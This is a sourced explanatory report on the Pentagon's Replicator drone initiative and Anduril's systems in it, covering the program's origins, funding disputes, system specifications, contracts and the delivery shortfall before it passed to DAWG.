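# Anduril Industries and the Pentagon's Replicator initiative

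## What was Replicator, and how was it meant to get weapons to troops faster?

Replicator was a US Department of Defense initiative to supply the armed forces with several thousand cheap drones and other uncrewed vehicles within two years. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced it on 28 August 2023 as a response to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The Pentagon kept most details secret, including how many systems it planned to buy, but it confirmed a handful of products. Anduril Industries, a young Californian company, supplies more of the products publicly linked to Replicator than any other company.

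Palmer Luckey, who had created the Oculus Rift virtual-reality headset, founded Anduril with four partners in 2017. Traditional contractors often develop weapons under contracts that reimburse their costs, but Anduril prefers to develop products "on our own dime", as its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Congress, and then sell them. In *Statement of Brian Schimpf*, Schimpf (2023) also told the House that software comes first in everything the company makes. Its Lattice platform combines data from Anduril's and other companies' sensors into a live picture of an area, and lets vehicles share data and tasks. Schimpf described the hardware as a way to deliver that software.

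The fullest account of Replicator is *Move Fast and Scale*, a history by Hicks and Aaron Sherman that Harvard's Belfer Center published in June 2026. The two designed the program. Hicks ran it, and Sherman, her speechwriter, argued for its name. Both left the Pentagon in January 2025, seven months before the program's deadline. *Is Replicator Replicable?* (Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler, 2025) provides a partial check on their account. Its three writers interviewed 29 people as Harvard master's students, though one of the three had recently worked for the Pentagon office that coordinated the initiative.

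### The announcement and the reasoning behind it

Hicks told an industry conference that the United States still benefits from weapons that are "large, exquisite, expensive, and few", but had been too slow to adopt ones that are "small, smart, cheap, and many". Breaking Defense's *‘Replicator’ revealed* (2023) reported that the goal was to field "multiple thousands" of "attritable autonomous systems" in several domains, including air, sea and land, within 18 to 24 months. The deadline was therefore August 2025, by which time publicly recorded deliveries numbered in the hundreds.

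"Attritable" is Pentagon jargon for something cheap enough to lose. The Congressional Research Service, in *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), defines attritable systems as comparatively low-cost ones for which the department tolerates a greater risk of loss. Air University's *Hicks Discusses Future Character of Warfare in London Keynote Address* gives similar official wording, that commanders can accept more risk in using them. Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* glosses the word as "expendable", which goes a little too far, because a scouting drone that a commander is willing to lose may return from many flights, unlike a drone that dives into its target with a warhead. Neither official definition sets a price ceiling, and one armed service asked early on for a definition that would not conflict with its other modernization plans.

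"Autonomous" here means that a machine does some part of its job, large or small, without a person steering it. Hicks's examples in the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023) included ships that pilot themselves, solar-powered sensor pods at sea, and ground vehicles that carry supplies or scout ahead of troops, so not everything she had in mind was a weapon. Autonomy matters partly because of staffing. Schimpf told the House that a manually piloted and monitored drone can need a crew of a dozen, and at that rate 3,000 drones would need 36,000 people. A more ambitious form of autonomy is swarming, in which uncrewed systems coordinate with one another to carry out a mission. The Congressional Research Service thought in January 2026 that swarming would probably still need advances in artificial intelligence or communications. Whether an autonomous machine may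 strike a target without a person's approval is a separate matter of policy.

Hicks proposed buying such systems in bulk to counter China's advantage in mass with "mass of our own". American ships and aircraft had grown more capable and more expensive for decades, so the military could afford fewer of them. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), called this a "death spiral" in testimony to Congress that October, which CNAS published as *Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change* (2023). He cited Ukraine as evidence that cheap systems could make up for the shortfall in numbers. By one estimate, Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, and it could sustain those losses because commercial drones were cheap to replace.

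Replicator's designers also wanted to force China to choose between using scarce or expensive missiles against cheap systems and leaving those systems alone. Scharre gave the example of the Orlan-10, a Russian surveillance drone priced at around $100,000. Ukrainian troops often didn't shoot it down because doing so would have used up a scarce surface-to-air missile. Schimpf described the United States as being at a similar disadvantage, firing $2 million missiles at $100,000 threats.

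This argument holds only if a defender who declines to shoot ends up worse off, as Ukrainian troops did when Russian drones directed artillery onto them. A defender can ignore a drone too weak to do harm. The drones must also stay cheap, but distances in the western Pacific are far greater than on the Ukrainian front, and the Congressional Research Service listed range and bad weather among its open questions about the chosen systems. Scharre warned that the Pentagon's buying system tends to add requirements and protection, each of which raises the price.

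Hicks also proposed that Replicator deliver a usable capability in two years at most. Major American weapons programs take 11 years on average to get that far from their formal start, according to a government audit that Scharre cited. Hicks wanted to close what officials call the "valley of death", in this case the gap between a working prototype and production in quantity. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst who testified at the same hearing as Scharre, said the acquisition system was "simply not capable of acting on the proposed timelines" except in very limited circumstances, and then only outside the normal budgeting rules.

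### How the Pentagon chose what to buy

The idea dates from June 2023, when Joy Shanaberger, Hicks's senior adviser for innovation, suggested that the Pentagon's leaders push one type of capability through the bureaucracy as a demonstration. The small team working on it called it a "Trojan Horse" and later just "The Thing". Hicks had senior leaders across the department agree in advance to a charter for the process. Under the charter, the problem chosen had to matter to several services, be moving too slowly, need an answer within the five-year budget plan, and be one that commercial technology might help solve. The charter did not mention the name Replicator or the choice of attritable autonomy as the first subject. Hicks and Sherman say this was because they had seen other leaders' ideas watered down in consultation and wanted the announcement to make it impossible to back out.

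Selection then went roughly as follows, going by their history and by the Defense Innovation Unit's *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative* (2023):

1. Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters responsible for American forces facing China, identified the missions where it needed help.
2. The armed services surveyed the systems they already had under way and nominated candidates.
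3. A working group, meeting about once a month, assessed the candidates and tried to remove whatever stood in their way.
4. A steering group led by Hicks and Admiral Christopher Grady, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, met each quarter to decide which systems to accelerate.
5. The services bought the chosen systems through their own acquisition offices.

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, chaired the working group and was what Hicks called the "engine room". Its staff and their colleagues worked out how many units a factory could produce, what each would probably cost, and which existing contracts the services could use to order them quickly. DIU also planned open solicitations, starting in December 2023, so that companies with no system already in a service's plans could compete.

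Replicator saved time mostly by doing steps at once instead of in sequence. Normally a combatant command, the Joint Staff and a military department each verify that a system meets an approved need, passing a memo from one office to the next. Under Replicator, they settled it together on a secure call. Other teams looked for money and studied production lines while systems were still being matched to missions. Hicks and Sherman say that defining needs and picking systems ordinarily takes one to two years. The steering group first met in late September 2023 (their text misprints the year as 2025), and Hicks approved the first batch of systems shortly before Christmas.

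Haley and colleagues write that Hicks bypassed the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the formal process for approving military requirements. In an anniversary speech in August 2024 (their history misprints the year as 2025), Hicks said her team had run the usual steps in parallel and was not building anything before its design was finished. The two accounts are probably compatible, since the same offices had to agree, but without the usual long paper trail. It helped that the team favored fairly mature technology over custom designs.

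Choosing systems faster did not make the services ready to receive them. The services still had to train units, plan maintenance and find people and facilities, and Haley and colleagues found that this preparation remained the largest bureaucratic obstacle to putting new technology into use. The lack of consultation before the announcement delayed that planning and added to the services' frustration. The insiders' history plays down these later effects of the secrecy that protected the idea at its launch.

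Replicator worked by giving higher priority to selected programs that a service already had or was about to start. A former defense official told Haley and colleagues that it "turned those autonomy orphans into winners". Hicks stressed that Replicator was neither a new office nor a "program of record", meaning an established program with its own place in the budget, and she said she would not ask Congress for new money in fiscal 2024. DIU led the coordinating team but did not take charge of the department's autonomous systems.

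Hicks gave Replicator this modest legal form largely to suit Senate appropriators. In July 2023, they had objected in writing to giving the Pentagon blanket authority to start programs outside the yearly budget review. They said they usually approved individual requests to move money and preferred that the military services do the buying.

### The money

In March 2024 Hicks put the cost at about $1 billion, split roughly evenly over two years. The services would have to find much of it within their existing budgets, and Haley and colleagues report that their resistance was greatest once they discovered this.

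The Pentagon asked Congress for permission to transfer $300 million of fiscal 2023 money to Replicator, and Congress appropriated $200 million for it in fiscal 2024. The two figures often appear together and total $500 million, half of the $1 billion. The Congressional Research Service lists the second sum as additional to the first. Haley and colleagues write as though Congress simply approved the transfer.

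Hicks and Sherman give a different account. The Pentagon asked to transfer money from accounts that had some to spare, but review by four congressional committees would have been slow. Appropriators instead cancelled the funding in those accounts and re-appropriated it for Replicator in the 2024 defense bill, which acknowledged "more than $200,000,000". If this account is right, some or all of the $200 million is the money from the transfer request, and adding the two would count it twice. Hicks and Sherman's version deserves more weight because they were directly involved and have no obvious reason to distort this detail. They also say the published figure was deliberately lower than the real total. The exact first-year sum therefore remains unknown, though Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote in April 2025 that Replicator had spent $500 million so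 far.

The Pentagon requested the second half of the funding, $500 million, for fiscal 2025, but Congress passed no regular defense appropriation that year. A separate budget law in July 2025 included $500 million for attritable autonomous systems, which Hicks and Sherman interpret as filling the gap.

A budget of $1 billion would allow about $330,000 per system if "multiple thousands" meant 3,000, though no exact number is public. The average would be $500,000 for 2,000 systems and $200,000 for 5,000. Some of the billion also went on software, testing and integration. If those took a quarter, an assumed share, the 3,000 systems would average $250,000 each. That is more than twice the price of an Orlan-10 and about an eighth of the price of the $2 million missile in Schimpf's example. The average covers both small drones and much larger vehicles. It may also be too low, because Hicks told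 whoever nominated hardware for the second batch of systems to find the money for it, so total spending under the Replicator name could exceed $1 billion.

### Anduril's position at the start

Schimpf testified to a House Armed Services subcommittee on 20 September 2023, three weeks after the announcement. His written statement does not mention Replicator, but it describes Anduril's aim as fielding smaller, cheaper autonomous systems "that can be produced at scale within 18-24 months", the same window Hicks had set. Schimpf argued that Congress had largely solved the problem of bringing new companies into defense work, and that the difficulty now was moving from prototype to production. He wanted the Pentagon to hold contests between working products instead of paper proposals, award a substantial contract immediately after each contest, and reopen large programs to competitors often.

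These proposals are reasonable, and they would also suit a company that has already spent its own money on finished products and needs buyers. Schimpf explicitly linked them to Replicator in early 2024, in an interview that a16z, an Anduril investor, published as *Securing America's Future* (2024). He praised the initiative as close to a free market, in which the government states what it needs, finds what is on sale and buys it without having paid for its development. He was only partly right, because the services nominated most of the early candidates from programs already under way, and Hicks and Sherman acknowledge in a footnote that some nominated systems still needed hardware or software work.

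Other executives were less happy. In December 2023 Hicks met industry leaders in California for off-the-record talks, and within days at least three of them had complained anonymously to Politico, which called the plans "disorganized and confusing" in its headline. Their complaints had some basis, since the Pentagon had not yet named any systems or published a budget. Hicks and Sherman now accept that giving a dollar figure earlier might have prevented some of the criticism.

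On 18 December, the day after the Politico story, Anduril publicly sided with the Pentagon in an essay titled "Why Replicator is critical for the future of defense". On LinkedIn the same day, Christian Brose, a senior Anduril executive, accused the unnamed critics of "adding bad form to bad thinking" and told them to "lend a hand, and shut the f--- up". (Defense One's *The Pentagon's new drone fixation* (2023) gives Brose's title as chief strategy officer, but Hicks and Sherman give a different one.) Hicks approved the first systems that same week without public notice.

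## Which Anduril systems were chosen, and what does each one do?

The Pentagon did not publicly attribute any product in the first batch of Replicator systems, tranche 1.1, to Anduril. The only product Hicks named when she announced the batch in May 2024 was AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Hicks Announces First Tranche of Replicator Capabilities* (2024). The Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that can circle while its operator looks for a target and then dive into it.

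Anduril was officially named in November 2024 in U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous Capabilities* (2024). This tranche 1.2 announcement covered two Anduril drones and an unnamed Anduril prototype. DIU chose the company's software a week later. The evidence for a fifth product comes from unnamed sources cited in DefenseScoop's *Second Replicator tranche to include Anduril's autonomous underwater drones* (2024).

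| System | Type | Route into Replicator | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost-X | Small reconnaissance helicopter drone | Army's company-level drone program | Pentagon confirmed it in November 2024 |
| Altius-600 | Tube-launched drone with an armed version | Marine Corps's Organic Precision Fires program | Pentagon confirmed it in November 2024 |
| Barracuda-500 | Jet-powered cruise missile | Enterprise Test Vehicle (ETV), an Air Force and DIU project | Pentagon confirmed Anduril as one of four makers; the press named the product |
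| Dive-LD | Three-ton undersea vehicle | Navy program office for advanced undersea systems | Unnamed sources told DefenseScoop; the Pentagon would not confirm it |
| Lattice for Mission Autonomy | Software for directing teams of uncrewed vehicles | DIU's Autonomous Collaborative Teaming contract | DIU confirmed it in November 2024 |

By mid-November 2024, more than 30 companies held Replicator contracts, but the two tranche announcements named only six hardware makers. Anduril was the only one of the six with more than one product, though a company with a classified order could have received more money or built more vehicles than Anduril.

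### Ghost-X

Ghost-X is a small helicopter with a single main rotor and a long rail underneath. It gives an Army company (roughly 100 to 200 soldiers) its own way to scout and find targets. A soldier can carry it in a rifle case and launch it within minutes from a small clearing. The rail supplies power and data connections, so troops can swap cameras or radio equipment in the field.

Anduril advertises 90 minutes of flight, a range of 25 km and a payload of 25 pounds (11 kg) for the Ghost-X in a press release carried by ASDNews, *Ghost-X Selected for US Army's Company Level sUAS Directed Requirement* (2024). Two weeks earlier, Breaking Defense's *Army selects 2 ‘attritable’ UASs for company-level recon, surveillance and target acquisition* (2024) reported lower figures from the company, 75 minutes of flight and a 20-pound payload. These are the manufacturer's maximums, and a fully loaded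 drone would normally fly for less time.

One operator with one controller can direct several Ghost-Xs through Lattice, which automates mission planning and flight. Anduril also lists "threat identification and engagement" among the automated functions, although the Army bought the drone for reconnaissance, surveillance and target acquisition. In Defense One's *Newest Replicator drones proven on battlefields of Ukraine*, a source familiar with the matter said Anduril's drones can pass data to one another over long distances. If a jammer interrupts the link, the source said, a drone can estimate the jammer's position and fly to where it can reconnect.

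The Army approved this drone requirement in June 2023, two months before Hicks announced Replicator. In September 2024 it chose Ghost-X and a competing quadcopter, the C-100 from Performance Drone Works. The U.S. Army (2024) acknowledged that DIU provided extra money to speed up the program. The C-100 carries up to 15 pounds and flies for up to 74 minutes, so the main advantage of Ghost-X is its payload, according to the makers' figures.

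The first order was $14.4 million for up to 48 drones from the two makers combined. That is about $300,000 per drone, close to the rough average for Replicator as a whole. Anduril declined to give DefenseScoop a price for Ghost-X. The $300,000 probably covers more than the aircraft, because a later Army order from Performance Drone Works included 80 cameras and 17 ground control stations along with 40 sets of the newer C100X. That order cost $15.3 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army awards $15.3 million contract to Performance Drone Works*. Even so, a commander would probably be less willing to lose a $300,000 drone than Ukrainian units are to lose their commercial ones.

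The Army has continued to buy Ghost-X without making it the standard drone. The contracts database HigherGov lists an April 2026 order worth $16.8 million, which attracted a single bid. The order cited "Department of War directives" (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), but the contract announcement does not mention Replicator. Unmanned Systems Technology (2025) reported that a competitor, Performance Drone Works, had received its third C-100 contract, worth $20.9 million, by September 2025. The second tranche of the Army program added another competitor, AeroVironment, which announced a $14.6 million award in *Army Selects AV's VAPOR® CLE for Medium Range Reconnaissance Program* (2026).

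### Altius-600, with and without a warhead

The Altius-600 is a small fixed-wing drone whose wings and tail flip open as it leaves a launch tube. Crews have launched it from helicopters, cargo planes, light trucks and larger drones. Anduril acquired it in 2021 when it bought the developer, Area-I. *Anduril ALTIUS* (Parsch, 2024) lists a length of 1 m, a wingspan of 2.5 m, a weight of 12 kg and a payload of up to 3.2 kg. It also lists a range of 440 km and an endurance of four hours, but at the listed top speed of 90 km/h the drone would cover only 360 km in that time. Either the range is too high or the speed or endurance is too low. Parsch warns that his sources vary.

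The ordinary Altius-600 is unarmed and reusable. It can carry cameras, jamming equipment or a radio relay, and it lands on its belly. The Altius-600M, which Anduril announced in 2022, carries an explosive warhead and flies one way. TWZ's *Our First Look At An ALTIUS-600M Loitering Munition Detonating* describes how the unarmed version could find a target for the armed one to strike.

The Pentagon called the drone the "Altius-600" but described the purchase as "scaling loitering munitions", which fits only the 600M. Shephard's *Second tranche of UAVs for Replicator programme announced* named the 600M. The Marines run Organic Precision Fires to give their units a weapon that can strike beyond the operator's line of sight, so they almost certainly wanted armed drones, perhaps with some unarmed ones for scouting or training. The Pentagon did not give a quantity or price.

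Anduril says one person can control several Altius drones. The Army tested this in 2022 with four waves of seven unarmed Altius-600s. A single operator controlled the drones as they searched for and attacked simulated enemy positions.

The Switchblade 600 is the closest disclosed competitor. AeroVironment's *Switchblade® 600* product page lists more than 40 minutes of flight and a range of at least 90 km if a second operator nearer the target takes over control. The Switchblade can sprint at 185 km/h, twice the top speed that Parsch gives for the Altius, but the Altius can stay up about six times as long and, on its advertised range, fly nearly five times as far. In a war over Taiwan, an Altius could cross the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, but a Switchblade at its listed range could not.

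Replicator left open which weapon of this size the Marines would adopt. In April 2026 they were still asking companies for ideas for a medium-sized version, according to Marine Corps Systems Command's *Portfolio Acquisition Executive Marine Corps seeks information on Organic Precision Fires* (2026). Anduril did win a production contract in the lighter category of the same program, which Vander Velde described for the Marine Corps in *On the Frontlines of Precision* (2025). Shephard's *Anduril awarded latest OPF-L contract* identifies the product as Bolt-M, a separate, smaller loitering munition. The Marines ordered 600 for $23.9 million, or about $40,000 each with ground equipment.

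Foreign militaries are also adopting the Altius. Janes reported that Taiwan, which had asked to buy 291 Altius-600Ms, received its first batch in August 2025. In October 2026 the Australian government said that its navy's Ghost Shark undersea vehicles, which Anduril also makes, could launch Altius drones.

### Barracuda-500 and the Enterprise Test Vehicle

The Air Force and DIU asked four companies to build ETV prototypes: Anduril, Integrated Solutions for Systems, Leidos Dynetics and Zone 5 Technologies. The two agencies wanted a cheap long-range air vehicle that factories could produce in quantity and engineers could use to test new components. The Pentagon said it would move "select" prototypes into large-scale production but did not say which ones.

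The Pentagon did not name Anduril's design, but Axios' *These drones made the Pentagon's cut for Replicator* identified it as the Barracuda-500. Rosenberg's *Anduril unveils Barracuda line of munitions* had already described the missile as an ETV competitor that September, and Defense Daily later reported that Anduril had launched it from pallets as part of the project. Together, these reports make the identification secure.

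The Barracuda-500 is the largest of three jet-powered vehicles that Anduril introduced together. An "M" after the number marks the missile version, and the other versions can carry sensors. Army Times (2026) reports that the 500M can carry a payload of 100 pounds (45 kg) and has a range of more than 500 nautical miles (926 km). The Aviationist (2026) reported that Anduril's product page lists a speed of up to 500 knots (about 926 km/h).

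Anduril builds the Barracuda missile for three kinds of launch. A cargo plane can drop a pallet carrying it, a fighter or bomber can carry it on metal lugs under the wing, and a rocket booster can lift it from the ground. After launch it flies itself. Anduril says it has tested Barracudas in "Networked Collaborative Autonomy flights", which suggests that the missiles exchanged data and coordinated their movements.

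The Barracuda now has the largest production plans of any Anduril product linked to Replicator. In May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with Anduril and three other companies on ground-launched missiles. Anduril's share is at least 1,000 missiles a year for three years, with deliveries due to begin in 2027. In July a second set of agreements covered air-launched missiles from Anduril, CoAspire and Zone 5.

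The July deal is a framework that sets terms for later contracts and contains no order for missiles, though press reports often call it a production agreement. The Department of War will award those contracts only if the missiles pass testing and win a competitive selection, and Congress must provide the authority and the money. Anduril had not yet flown the wing-carried version when it signed. It first flew the pallet-launched version in September 2024 and says it has made dozens of successful flights since.

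The Air Force wants to pay about $218,000 per missile (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force turns to cheaper cruise missiles*), compared with more than $1.3 million for the established Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missile. It intends to buy up to 8,000 a year across all the competing companies. (Airforce Technology mistakenly describes all 8,000 as Barracudas.) Over five years, it plans to buy 28,000 (TWZ, *USAF Plans To Buy 28,000 Low-Cost Cruise Missiles In Five Years*). At the target price, these would cost about $6.1 billion, roughly six times the announced budget for the first round of Replicator.

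The department did not mention Replicator when it announced either set of agreements, but three of the four ETV makers now have a missile agreement. Anduril and Zone 5 appear in both sets, and Leidos appears in the ground-launched one. This overlap is only limited evidence of Replicator's influence, because Zone 5's missile came out of a separate Air Force program whose first purpose was to supply Ukraine. The evidence is stronger for the Barracuda, because its ETV flights gave Anduril a test record to show buyers. Replicator accelerated ETV, which was an existing project, so it accounts for some of the speed of development but little of the invention.

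Anduril says it aims to be building Barracuda-500s at a rate in the "high single-digit thousands" a year by the end of 2026. It opened a $40 million plant in Southern California this year and plans to move production to a much larger one in Ohio. In September an Air Force laboratory tested the Barracuda-M family for four days and certified that it met the service's open-architecture standard, according to Satam (2026), in *AFRL Certifies Anduril’s Barracuda-M as Open Systems Architecture Compliant*. Such standards are meant to let the Air Force replace one company's component with another's without redesigning the weapon.

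### Dive-LD

Dive-LD is an undersea vehicle weighing about three tons, with a 3D-printed outer shell. Anduril says it can work on its own for up to ten days and dive to 6,000 m. Its advertised uses include mapping the seabed, gathering intelligence, and hunting mines and submarines. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so an operator can't steer it continuously from a distance. Crews plan the mission beforehand, and the vehicle navigates and collects data by itself until they can contact or recover it.

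In August 2024 unnamed sources told DefenseScoop that the Navy had nominated Dive-LD for tranche 1.2 and that Pentagon leaders had selected it. The Pentagon said it had nothing to confirm, and Anduril declined to comment. In its November announcement, the Pentagon acknowledged classified "maritime uncrewed systems", which could describe Dive-LD or many other vehicles.

The report is probably correct, because DefenseScoop used similar sources for *Army moves to rapidly field Anduril's Ghost-X drones via Replicator*, and the Pentagon confirmed the Ghost-X selection the following month. The Navy was certainly interested in the vehicle. It had chosen Anduril's Dive family for a separate prototype project in February 2024 (Macey, 2024, *U.S. Navy Selects Anduril to Develop Underwater Drones*), and it used a Dive-LD in an exercise off San Diego that March.

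One of DefenseScoop's sources put the price at about $2.5 million each. A hundred would use a quarter of Replicator's announced $1 billion, so the Navy could have bought only a small number compared with the program's "multiple thousands". The price is also high for a system described as "attritable", unless the comparison is with a crewed submarine, which costs billions.

### Lattice for Mission Autonomy

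A Ghost-X, a Switchblade and a robotic boat come from different makers and do not automatically share data or instructions. Separate controls for each type would add to the staffing problem that Schimpf described to Congress, and a drone that found a target might have no direct way to alert a boat that could attack it. DIU therefore bought a shared software layer for Replicator so that different kinds of vehicle could work as one team, which it calls "heterogeneous collaboration".

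DIU chose seven companies in November 2024 for two related jobs, C4ISRNET (2024) reported. Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero won prototype contracts for Autonomous Collaborative Teaming, which coordinates the vehicles. Aalyria, Higher Ground, IoT/AI and Viasat won contracts for ORIENT, which is meant to keep the vehicles and their commanders connected under electronic attack. A total of 251 companies submitted proposals. DIU did not disclose the value of the contracts, according to Breaking Defense (2024).

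Anduril's entry was Lattice for Mission Autonomy, the version of its Lattice platform for directing teams of vehicles. The company described it in a press release that ASDNews published as *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy for Replicator Systems*. Suppose an operator has to find and destroy an anti-aircraft missile launcher somewhere along a coast. Engineers have already connected each vehicle to Lattice, so the operator can see the team's sensors, payloads and weapons in one place. The operator selects a group of vehicles and tells them to search the area.

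The software then divides the work among the vehicles. Some search separate strips of coast, and another may hold a position where it can relay their signals. When one detects a possible launcher, others can track it while armed vehicles time their flights to arrive together. The operator directs the team without steering each vehicle.

If the enemy jams communications, the vehicles can try to pass messages along a chain or move to where the signal is better, as Defense One's source described for Anduril's drones. If they lose contact completely, they have to rely on the instructions and data they have on board. Anduril says the software also works without satellite navigation, though its release does not explain how. The usual substitutes are motion sensors that estimate position from the last known point, and cameras that match the ground below to a stored map. The Pentagon's weapons policy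 determines whether a vehicle that has lost contact may still attack.

Anduril says one soldier carried out a similar mission at an Army exercise in 2023, using several uncrewed aircraft to locate, identify and destroy a missile site. It also says Lattice connected more than a dozen uncrewed systems and data feeds at a Pacific Fleet exercise in 2024. These company-reported demonstrations are relevant but far smaller than DIU's goal of coordinating hundreds or thousands of vehicles. They do not show that the software could manage a thousand vehicles under heavy jamming, when radio capacity is scarce and vehicles hold conflicting information.

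Anduril also had a commercial reason to want this role, because the supplier of the shared software could influence which vehicles work well with it. DIU guarded against this by choosing three suppliers and buying the software separately from the hardware. Aditi Kumar, then a DIU deputy director, called for "government-owned architectures" in Defense One's *DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms* (2024). Anduril promises an open architecture, which lets other companies connect their products. Government ownership goes further, because the Pentagon would control the connections and could replace Anduril more easily.

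The Army has since made it easier to buy Lattice and other Anduril products. In March 2026 the U.S. Army (2026) announced a ten-year contract that replaces more than 120 separate purchasing arrangements with the company. The Army can spend up to $20 billion under the contract but did not commit to spending that amount. The announcement does not mention Replicator.

### Did Replicator buy Anduril's counter-drone products?

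No public announcement shows that the Pentagon has chosen an Anduril system for Replicator 2, the second round of the initiative, which it announced in September 2024. The round's purpose is to detect and stop hostile drones, and Anduril makes equipment for this. The first purchase the Pentagon announced under Replicator 2 was from another company, Fortem Technologies, whose interceptor drones catch other drones in nets.

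Anduril has sold counter-drone software to the Pentagon outside any declared Replicator purchase. HigherGov lists a May 2026 Army order, worth up to $4.8 million, to integrate Lattice into counter-drone defenses for Joint Interagency Task Force 401. The task force's director had earlier welcomed the Army's $20 billion contract as a step toward a common command system for such defenses. An earlier Replicator purchase is possible, because tranche 1.1 included counter-drone systems that the Pentagon kept classified.

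## Did Replicator deliver, and did Anduril's systems work?

By the summer of 2025, shortly before its deadline, Replicator had supplied military units with hundreds of systems, but its goal was multiple thousands. The Pentagon has never published a final count. Anduril's Ghost and Altius drones and its Lattice software have all failed at times in tests, exercises or combat, although public reports do not show that Replicator paid for any of the units that failed.

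### The forecasts and the count

Bill Greenwalt liked the idea of cheap drones but doubted that the Pentagon's ordinary buying system could meet the timeline. He told Congress in October 2023 that the odds were "pretty much stacked against success", according to the hearing transcript, *Can It Work?* (House Armed Services Committee, 2024).

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the same hearing that Replicator had the wrong aim. He argued that China would be fighting close to home and could produce targets more cheaply than the United States could produce successful shots at them. He wanted drones that commanders could combine in ways China had not planned for. That requires the vehicles, control software and radio networks to work together. Clark thought this integration was the biggest challenge and that the Pentagon was not yet addressing it.

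T.S. Allen, an Army officer who directed Replicator 1 at DIU, left the post in June 2025. Two months later, he gave the best public count so far at an event transcribed in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025). He said that by the time he left, his team had delivered hundreds of drones and put thousands more on contract. Allen counted this as "mission accomplished", but Hicks had promised to field multiple thousands, and the drones still on contract had not reached units. Even if his team had delivered 900 drones and the goal was only 2,000, troops had less than half of what she had promised about two months before the deadline.

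The Pentagon would not confirm or update Allen's figures. An unnamed official would say only that the administration was ensuring a "successful transition of proven Replicator capabilities", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative*. A DIU official called Replicator a "prototype effort", though the program was meant to get products past the prototype stage. The Congressional Research Service had already warned that the lack of information, even in classified form, could raise doubts about whether the Pentagon had properly analyzed the initiative's costs and capabilities. Some members of Congress had complained that they could not get details.

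Hicks and Sherman write that they "cannot say for sure" whether industry delivered enough by the deadline, and that it may have done so since, which is plausible given the thousands on contract. They quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who told senators in June 2025 that Replicator 1 had made "enormous strides toward" fielding multiple thousands of systems, which suggests it had not yet fielded that many. They also quote Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads Indo-Pacific Command, the program's main customer. Asked about Replicator in December 2025, he answered "It's alive" and said his forces were exercising with it in secure settings. This is good evidence that units were using the systems, but he did not say how many they had.

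Allen described an Army brigade commander who had taken over a unit with no modern drones. Replicator supplied it with Switchblade 600s, Ghost-Xs and C-100s, and in exercises the commander found them among his most lethal weapons. His staff then spent about an hour telling the Replicator office what still needed fixing. Allen thought the Army probably needed ten times what Replicator had delivered. He also thought the program's most important effect would be at sea, where it pushed the Navy to change how it bought uncrewed boats.

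### Why deliveries fell short

In September 2025, The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Military Is Struggling to Deploy AI Weapons* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Replicator had missed its goal and that troops had struggled to figure out how to use some of the systems. The sources said some products were unreliable, and others cost too much or took too long to make for the Pentagon to buy enough of them. Some people blamed the armed services for proposing systems that were not ready. The Pentagon had also struggled to find software that could command large numbers of drones from different companies, the problem Clark had described two years earlier.

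Aditi Kumar, the former DIU deputy director, told the Brookings audience that the choice of immature products was partly deliberate. Replicator bought some systems that were ready to scale, such as the Switchblade, and took risks on newer ones to bring in more manufacturers. She acknowledged that some of the newer systems had not succeeded within two years. This approach was a reasonable way to build an industry, but it did not suit a public promise to deliver thousands of systems by a fixed date.

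Kumar also defended the spending on software, because thousands of drones are of little use to a commander who cannot direct them. The timing is harder to defend, because DIU did not announce its suppliers of shared software, including Anduril, until November 2024. That was 13 months after Clark's warning, and it left nine months to integrate vehicles that the services had been choosing for a year.

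Hicks and Sherman put more emphasis on money. Congress passed the 2024 defense appropriation six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. Without them, the Pentagon operated under stopgap laws, which largely freeze spending at the previous year's amounts, line by line, and so make it hard to fund anything new or growing. But Hicks said in January 2025, ten months after the first delay ended, that Replicator was on track. If she was right, the late 2024 appropriation did not by itself cause the shortfall. The lack of a regular 2025 appropriation may have contributed, but it can't explain unreliable drones or missing software. Hicks and Sherman also mention high winds and wildfires in Southern California, which interrupted production at AeroVironment, the maker of the Switchblade.

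Greenwalt was right about the full goal but too pessimistic about the services' own purchasing offices, which got hundreds of systems to units in under two years, with DIU and Hicks removing obstacles.

### What replaced Replicator

After the deadline, the Pentagon moved Replicator 1 to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new division of US Special Operations Command. The Journal reported that DAWG had less than two years to deliver. Kumar told the newspaper the move was "natural at this point". Defense One's opinion article *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) says the Pentagon "officially dissolved" Replicator in late 2025, whereas Hicks and Sherman say its core endures. Both accounts say DAWG took over the work, so they differ mostly over the label.

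DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026, less than half of what Replicator had planned to spend in a year. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), only $1 billion of this was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. Breaking Defense considered such a bill unlikely to pass.

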